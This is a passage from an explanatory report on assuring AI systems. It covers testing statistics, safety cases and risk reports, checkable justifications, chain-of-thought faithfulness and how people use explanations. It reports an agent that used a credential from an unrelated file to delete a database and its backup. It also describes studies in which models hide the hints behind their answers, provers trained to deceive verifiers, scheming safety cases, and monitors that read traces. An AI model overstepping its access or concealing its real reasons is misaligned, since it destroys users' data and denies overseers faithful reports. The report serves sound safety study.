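Model risk rises with the model's influence on a decision and with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose without 24 hours of observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other example, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and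 the overall risk medium.

The evidence must then match the risk. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for minimal information about how the developer built and tested it. For a high-risk model, it may ask for full details of the design, data, training and evaluation, and it expects stricter performance targets. The agency issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025. It remains a draft and is non-binding, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), last updated on 18 October 2026.

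A second source of evidence should lower a model's influence only if it would catch the model's mistakes. Measuring a sample of vials will reveal that a machine underfilled a whole batch but may miss a single bad vial. An engineer who approves every deletion the agent proposes doesn't reduce the agent's influence, but a program that blocks any deletion without a tested backup does, at least for permanent losses.

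### What testing alone can show

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A run of 300 trials without a failure gives a bound of 1 per cent. Supporting the claim of 1 in 25,000 for the database agent would take about 75,000 failure-free trials, and 1 in a million would take about three million. If one trial fails, the number needed for 1 in 25,000 rises to about 119,000. If the developer then changes the agent to fix the fault, the earlier trials strictly no longer count, because they tested a different system.

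Small tests let many unsafe systems through. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, required each skill to complete 100 runs without a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1 per cent of runs would still pass 37 per cent of the time. For a skill that passes, the study puts the upper bound on the abort rate at 3.6 per cent instead of 3 because it uses a two-sided interval.

Some targets are too strict for developers to verify by direct testing. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) assesses agents that configure computer networks and says a deployable agent should damage existing services in only about 1 run in 100,000. No current system comes close, and showing that one meets the target would take about 300,000 runs without such damage. *CUBICS* (2026) says it is impractical to drive self-driving cars enough miles to show that catastrophic events are rare.

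The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs of one task provide a lot of evidence about that task but little about any other. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating the zeros that AI developers report as if they came from simple independent trials. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counts tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google makes 5 to 30 attempts at each Gemini challenge.

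*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean record supports in tests of dangerous abilities, where the agent never managed the dangerous task, also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose testers divide the task into four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5 per cent confidence, that record is still compatible with a success rate of about 9 per cent at every stage, which gives a chance of about 6 in 100,000 of passing all four without a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it can make 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 per cent, compared with only ten if it keeps its progress.

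Testers who keep going until the results look good are also likely to stop during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule that allows for this. The rule keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen before, and the bound is valid whenever testing stops. The bound has to come from the test results because, without assumptions about how failures are distributed, no number of tests chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough. There could always be many rare failures left to find.

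### Filling the gap

A good argument can greatly reduce the testing needed. In the database case, permanent loss requires both a wrong deletion and a failed backup. Suppose the agent makes no wrong deletion in 3,000 trials, and engineers restore backups 300 times without a failure. The upper bounds on the two failure rates are then 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. This is better than the claim requires, and it took 3,300 tests instead of 75,000. Since each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the company can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

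The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. In the PocketOS case, a wrong deletion also destroyed the backup. If that happens in one wrong deletion in ten, the bound becomes about 1 in 9,000 and the claim is no longer supported. A machine-checked proof could show that the program guarding the backups never accepts a deletion command from the agent, but it would cover only that program. Engineers would still need practice restores to show that the backups work.

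Assessors can also combine evidence from different sources in a single estimate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses how to do this for self-driving cars, starting from what assessors have reason to believe before the road tests. Suppose a design review makes engineers 90 per cent sure that a guard program has no fault, and a fault would cause a failure in 1 use in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of a fault falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If a fault would cause a failure in only 1 use in 100,000, the same trials lower the chance only to 9.7 per cent. Testing is good at ruling out common failures, but most of the evidence against rare ones has to come from the design review. An overconfident review would make the estimate too optimistic, so some assessors start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

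Operating limits make the claim easier to support. If the agent can reach only test databases under a certain size, the company has fewer kinds of mistake to worry about, and its trials can resemble real use more closely. A daily limit on deletions also caps the damage the agent can do before somebody notices a problem.

A staged release gathers evidence while little is at risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that bases each stage on the confidence gained from safe driving so far. A simple version starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next m will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean deletions, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing the next 10 without a failure, but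 only a 50 per cent chance of completing the next 1,000. The company should therefore expand slowly unless it has other evidence. It should also begin with data it can restore, because a staged release allows some failures to happen.

### Safety cases and risk reports for advanced AI

AI developers have adopted safety cases mainly to address catastrophic risks. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and its researchers have since written outline cases for others to build on. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

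Google DeepMind published a detailed safety case in 2025 on whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the argument. A model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show both in Google DeepMind's tests, so the company concluded that it could not cause severe harm in this way.

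The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure but disputed its starting point, the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Neither incident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but they do show that ordinary checks can let one disastrous change through, which weakens the claim. If the claim is false, the argument fails even with good test results on stealth.

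Anthropic publishes risk reports on the company's models as a whole. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

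| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The February report mostly concerned Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion two months later. The ratings cover only catastrophes large enough to threaten global stability, so the deletion doesn't contradict them. A business that wants to know whether the model is safe to use with its database needs a separate safety case.

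Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's August report also relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If they did, the fact that nobody had seen them misbehave in secret would be much weaker evidence. Several parts of the argument depend on this claim, so they could all fail if it is wrong.

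These ratings are hard to compare with engineering levels because they are in words. "Very low" might mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in a million to another, and outsiders can't tell how much the risk rose between February and August. The wording does at least convey doubt. In a later assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but held that judgment "with some uncertainty".

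### Bias, false precision and paperwork

Like the Canadian departments that rate their own systems, developers that write their own safety cases have a reason to reach a favourable conclusion. Even honest authors tend to notice evidence that supports their case, so the usual remedy is again independent review. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. A conclusion can therefore be right even when the case for it is poor, and a reviewer who checks only the conclusion will miss this.

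Reviewers need time and access. METR saw some unpublished material, but the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case relied almost entirely on published documents and worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on the model's release, or whether its "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

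Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning outside reviewers to find defeaters. They suggest prioritizing these doubts by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. For the database agent, a doubt about shared credentials would rank near the top because it is plausible, would defeat the argument if correct, and is easy to check.

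Putting numbers on confidence would make safety cases easier to compare, but the numbers may be little more than guesses. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on a small part of a cyber-risk case with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, their confidence in the whole would have been only about 70 per cent. They doubt that anyone can reach 99.3 per cent on questions that depend on judgement about the future.

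They also had language models play a panel of experts to estimate some of the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may all make the same mistake. Developers can partly avoid this problem by making a more modest claim, because it is easier to be confident that the chance of a major loss is below 1 per cent than that the system poses no risk. A safety case should then give the claimed failure rate and its authors' confidence in it, and say whether each figure comes from measurement or judgement.

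A safety case can still become a long document that nobody uses, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are at risk of it because many of their cases start only when a model is ready for release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its final tests. They recommend starting the case early in development and updating it until the system is retired. For the database agent, the case should be reopened after a new model version, a new credential or a failed practice restore.

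AI adds to this danger because it can now write a convincing safety case that no human has thought through. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore also require whoever approves a system to show that they understand the argument. That person would have to explain it, predict what the system will do in new situations, challenge weak points and revise their view when the facts change. They would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. An engineer approving the database agent, for example, should be able to say what would happen if the backup account's password leaked. The researchers have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

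## Making a justification checkable

An engineer asked to approve an AI-written safety case needs a way to test the argument without redoing all the work. So does a loan officer reviewing a recommended refusal, or a doctor reviewing a recommended dose. The form of the justification determines what they can test.

### Six forms of justification

The table ranks six forms by how much a successful check establishes. In each case, the claim is that a company can safely delete an old database.

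| Form | Example | Cost of checking | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "Nobody needs it" | None, because there is nothing to check | Only that the system gave this answer | Everything, apart from what the system's track record suggests |
| Stated reasons | "No program has used it for 90 days" | A few minutes' reading | The reasons would support the deletion if they were true | Whether they are true, and whether they produced the decision |
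| Cited sources | The same reasons, with a link to the access log | Opening each source and finding the passage | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the system left out |
| Reproducible procedure | A script that searches every program for the database's address | Access to the company's systems, and time to run the script | Anyone who follows the steps gets the same result | Whether these are the right steps |
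| Independent second derivation | Another engineer, who hasn't seen the first answer, traces who uses the data | About as much as the original work | The answer probably doesn't depend on one person's slip | Mistakes that both share |
| Machine-checked proof | A proof that the deletion program always refuses unless a backup test has passed | Computer time, and reading the statement that was proved | The statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true, and whether the statement covers what matters |

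The effort needed to check a justification doesn't rise steadily down the table. A formal proof can take months to write and minutes to check, while deriving a result a second time takes the checker as much work as it took the author. Even an easy check takes some thought. Anyone can open a 90-day access log, but the checker has to notice that it may not show a program that uses the database once a year.

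A second derivation is a weaker check when it shares sources of error with the first. Suppose a dosing system gets the dose wrong for 4 patients in 100, and so does a pharmacist who works out each dose separately. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for only about 1 patient in 600. But if half of the system's errors come from out-of-date kidney results that the pharmacist also uses, 2 patients in 100 will get a wrong dose that the second calculation can't catch. A new blood test would help those patients more than a third calculation from the same results.

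### How many checks are enough

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person can accept an argument from a language model that they could not have produced themselves. They aim for "verifiability without transparency", where the person relies on checks to decide, without knowing how the model reached its answer. The person picks a point to test, the model supplies the details, and the person accepts the claim after enough checks pass or rejects it at the first failure.

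A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. For example, suppose a conference schedule must satisfy J requirements. If the schedule contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it.

Spot checks are good at finding common errors but poor at finding a single fatal exception. If a fifth of the references in a long report are false, checking 14 of them at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding one. If just one of a company's 400 programs still uses the old database, an engineer would have to check 380 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

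Some problems are structured so that any error is easy to detect. To check that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, a person can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random list. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, each check takes about 3 million steps, compared with about a billion for multiplying A and B directly.

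People also make mistakes when they check, and every extra check gives them another chance to reject a true claim. If a reviewer carries out 98 per cent of checks correctly, a true claim passes all five of five checks about 90 per cent of the time, but all 20 of 20 checks only 67 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can meet targets for both accepting few false claims and rejecting few true ones when one large check can't, provided each small check is sufficiently easier to carry out correctly. They tested their approach only with language models, so we don't yet know how reliably people would carry out these checks.

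### Why a fluent account may be unfaithful

Checking whether a reason is true doesn't show whether it produced the decision. Developers usually train language models to give right answers or answers that people like, and neither goal requires the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the answer. A model that has learned from millions of human explanations can write a plausible one for almost any answer.

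Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's reasoning trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study that planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning led a model to rely on such hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

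Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Another language model then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint:

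| Hint | Influenced answers | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

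The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Longer traces were not consistently more faithful. The model with the longest traces ranked tenth of the 12, and the one with the second-shortest ranked second.

These rates depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same traces gave 82.6 per cent overall and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its 2025 result, an increase Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models have become that much more faithful.

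People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

A trace that doesn't mention an improper influence is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose an applicant's postcode improperly affects 10 per cent of a bank's refusals, and traces mention the postcode only when it had an effect. If traces mention it in 70 per cent of the affected refusals, a refusal whose trace doesn't mention it still has about a 3 per cent chance of having been affected. If they mention it in 25 per cent, the chance is nearly 8 per cent. A trace that does mention the postcode gives the bank something specific to investigate.

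### Cues that arrive through tools

An agent gets much of its information from files, emails and search results, where hints may be less obvious. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August with 15 models and 5,100 prompts. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's political views. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. The text either stated the user's preference or was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

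The answers followed the preference in 43 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. For all 15 models, the trace less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the preference came through a tool or when the model had to infer it. The share of all these prompts in which a model followed the preference without recording that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

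Instructions didn't reliably fix this. When the researchers told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source, the gap between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mostly because the traces became less complete for user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning made little difference.

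Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Showing it the reasoning trace as well as the answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.02, with no detectable benefit when the preference came through a tool. The PocketOS agent found its access token in an unrelated file, and a monitor might learn little from the trace in a case like that.

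*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting a reason in a model's reasoning trace, such as a made-up argument for leaving Einstein out of an answer. It reports that such reasons affect what models write but that the models don't disclose their influence.

*CRoS* (October 2026) reports that a new training reward improves both accuracy and faithfulness. It tests faithfulness using open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint, so a switch to the hinted answer is less likely to be a lucky guess. But developers can increase mentions of the hint without making traces more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that a method of adjusting a model's activations may only draw the model's attention to the hint. The trace might then mention a hint that played no part in the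 answer. All these tests check for an influence that the researchers planted, so a good score doesn't show that the rest of the trace is faithful.

### When a model explains someone else's decision

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (May 2026) applies a similar caution to language models that explain people's decisions. Wang argues that predicting a choice, writing a plausible reason for it and explaining it each need different evidence. A model could predict well from correlations and then add a persuasive story. People do something similar. In one experiment, participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after researchers secretly switched their selections.

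Suppose a bank wants to know why its loan officers refuse some applicants with good scores. A language model predicts these refusals accurately and attributes them to irregular income. Under Wang's four-part standard, the bank should credit the model with explaining the refusals only if it does the following:

- **Name the target.** The bank must specify what the explanation is about, such as the information officers notice or a rule they follow.
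- **Rule out weaker rivals.** The evidence must distinguish the account from a story that any fluent model could write after seeing the refusals.
- **Use evidence that fits the target.** The bank could show officers pairs of files that differ only in how regular the income is.
- **Limit the claim.** A result for these officers and this type of loan doesn't show that the model can explain human decisions in general.

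One objection is that an explanation is good enough if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts that such explanations are useful but would credit the model only with generating a rationale. The distinction matters to a refused applicant. If the officers refused because of the applicant's neighbourhood, an explanation that cites irregular income would lead the applicant to contest the wrong reason.

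Wang treats a model's account of its own decisions as a separate problem, but the same four requirements seem reasonable there too. The evidence is easier to get, because engineers can rerun a model as often as they like with one input changed.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether the solutions were correct.

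The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to score how likely a solution was to be correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions and earned rewards when the verifier scored them highly, but they had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. In each new round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones.

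Ideally, the result would have two properties. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score from 0 to 1 for solution z to problem x, then:

- completeness: for every x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v(x, z) = 1;
- soundness: for every x, v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect z that any prover of the same kind could write.

Neural networks reach neither property exactly, but over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged its solutions more quickly and accurately, although only a small model had checked them during training. By the end, the solutions were as easy for people to check as they had been before training.

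Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost compared with training for correctness alone a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports this loss as about 60 per cent accuracy against 80. In a high-stakes setting, 20 extra errors per 100 answers would outweigh the gain in legibility unless checking caught most of them. The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. People found these harder to spot in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues describe that part of their study as a potentially flawed pilot.

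Training a model to make its solutions checkable can lower its accuracy. Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. On their test, the solver alone was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a single model trained in roughly the original way. They used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the results easier to check.

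The paper calls a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. A faithful translation needn't follow the solver's reasoning, so it can justify the answer well but explain poorly how the solver found it. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a reader who has checked every step knows the answer is right.

### A proof nobody could read through

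The gap between being certain of a result and understanding it became extreme in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

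At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading 17 million lines would take more than 20 working years. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Yet within a day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities, which maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had confirmed four things:

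- **The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.** The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version, which rules out a proof of something easier under the same name.
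- **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

These checks use most of the forms in the table. The procedure is reproducible, several people built the checkers independently, and a machine confirmed the proof. People had to read and judge only the statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

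Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them. Rubinstein also confirmed a shortened version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November. At the same pace, a person could read this version in just over a month, but understanding it would be much harder.

Understanding is progressing more slowly. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, still a draft, has 265 pages and rests on thirteen hypotheses stated without proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, had argued in September that proofs are valuable partly as a sign of human understanding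 and lose some of that value without it. Knowing that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true is enough to rely on every theorem that assumed it, but mathematicians need to know why the proof's method works to adapt it to a new problem.

Adding a readable account to a formal proof doesn't necessarily close this gap. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof accompanying another AI-assisted result, on the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The computer's check of the Lean proof therefore doesn't verify the text that people read. Similarly, a model's reasoning trace can differ from the process that produced its answer.

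### What the loan, the dose and the deletion leave out

Few high-stakes decisions can be stated as completely as the Riemann hypothesis. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that classical results about proof systems don't apply directly when a decision depends on human judgement or an outside database. Its example is using hundreds of pages of records to work out which laws a company has broken. An expert could read all the records, but this would be very expensive.

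In the loan case, a programmer could prove that the bank's software never approves anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. The proof wouldn't show that the applicant's recorded income is right, that the file no longer lists the paid-off car loan, or that 40 per cent is a fair limit.

A proof could show that the software never recommends more digoxin than a published table allows for a given weight and kidney test result. But the test result may be old, the table may suit younger patients better, and the patient may prefer a different risk.

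For the deletion, formal methods can cover more. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may do what. A company could prove that its rules protect its backups, but it couldn't prove that the backups work or that nobody wants the data.

In each case, the proof covers a rule, but the decision also depends on facts about the world and what people value. Proving the rule is still worthwhile if the program will apply it thousands of times, because the work of writing the proof is then spread over many decisions.

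### Choosing the right check

The form of justification should depend on how serious an error would be and which errors the check can catch. A film recommendation needs at most a stated reason, while a refused €10 phone contract needs a reason with its source. For the loan, the bank should cite a document for each figure and give a calculation that the applicant can repeat. A second officer should decide contested cases from the original documents.

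When an AI recommends a dose of a dangerous drug, someone should calculate the dose separately using a recent blood result. Before an irreversible deletion, a company should require a practice restore and the owner's agreement. If the practice restore costs $200 and a wrong deletion costs $500,000, the restore is worth doing if it lowers the chance of a wrong deletion by more than 1 in 2,500.

Kirchner and colleagues hold that correctness matters more than understanding, especially in high-stakes settings. This is right when someone can test the answer before acting on it and the test covers everything that matters. If a backup restores perfectly, it makes no difference whether the agent gave its real reason for believing the backup worked. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument for judging AI statements by whether they are true instead of whether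 the system believes them. Anyone can compare a statement with the world, but it isn't clear what it means for an AI system to believe something.

A faithful account of a model's reasons matters more when the reason itself could make the decision wrong, as when a bank's model uses an applicant's postcode as a proxy for race. The bank shouldn't rely on the model's own account to find this out. It can rerun the application with a different postcode and see whether the result changes, although other inputs, such as the applicant's school, may also indicate race.

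The company also needs to know what led to a decision after something goes wrong, so that it knows what to fix. If an agent deletes a database, a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran is more reliable than the agent's own explanation. The log won't contain the agent's reasons, but it can show that the agent used a credential from an unrelated file. The company can then remove that credential.

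## How people use explanations when more is at stake

A log or a cited document protects people only if someone looks at it. People say they want more explanation when more is at stake, but experiments on how they use explanations are less encouraging.

### What people ask for

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who weren't AI experts. In one study, 170 Americans considered 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for the system to be explainable, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings hardly changed when the system advised a person instead of making the decision. In representative American and British samples, people rated explainability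 about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

Parole and photo albums differ in more than their stakes, so the researchers also had 84 people rate several versions of the same five uses, such as allocating vaccines. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points, or a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33). Scarcity, such as a vaccine shortage, raised it by 0.49 points.

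The researchers then made people trade accuracy against explainability, using a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" system to the reverse. People leaned towards accuracy, and high stakes increased that lean only a tiny amount, with a d of 0.12 among 112 people who saw every version and 0.06 among 1,344 who each saw one. The slider's design also tilts answers towards accuracy, because a system that is never right is useless even if it can be fully explained.

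*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* describes a similar result from citizens' juries. It suggests that people may value explainability less in healthcare than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume.

Even when people want an explanation, someone has to decide what goes into it. Singh, Cheong and colleagues (2021), in *LEx*, propose a framework called layers of explanation. For a refused loan, the layers are:

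- **Baseline:** the decision alone.
- **Layer 1:** the facts that counted, such as income.
- **Layer 2:** what would have to be different, such as an income above a stated figure.
- **Layer 3:** what the applicant could do about it, such as getting a second job.

A designer first asks who needs the explanation and why, then chooses a layer based on the stakes and how sensitive each fact is, meaning how strongly the person may react to it. Higher stakes don't always lead to a higher layer. An employee locked out of a computer account gets all three layers, because few people mind being told to wait 48 hours. The borrower gets two layers unless they ask for more, because applicants in an earlier study found advice to look for a better-paid job condescending.

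Singh and colleagues illustrate the framework but don't test it. The framework offers sensible advice about tone, but it could lead a designer to leave out facts that people need. In one of their examples, an accused person is denied bail because of a statistical link to a legally protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Hearing this may be painful, which is a good reason to word the explanation carefully, but the accused can't challenge the decision without knowing the grounds for it.

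### An empty reason at the copying machine

A famous experiment suggests that people pay attention to reasons only when agreeing would cost them something. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason. Others heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

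| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit once they hear anything that sounds like a reason, but think about the reason when the favour is large. If this also held for AI explanations, readers would recognise empty ones when the stakes were highest.

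The evidence is too thin to rely on. The effect of the empty reason is a difference of only five people, 14 versus 9. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason helped 33 percentage points more with small favours than with large ones, with a standard error of 19, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 70 points.

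Later studies haven't settled the matter. Folkes (1984), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, failed to reproduce the result in two studies, of 42 and 96 people, though the wording was somewhat different. In another of Folkes's studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, sent 280 students daily texts reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason, such as "because your participation is precious", made no reliable difference, according to the consultancy Irrational Labs.

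Results for AI are also mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies of "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no useful content. In one study, placebic explanations changed people's trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

### Checking as a cost

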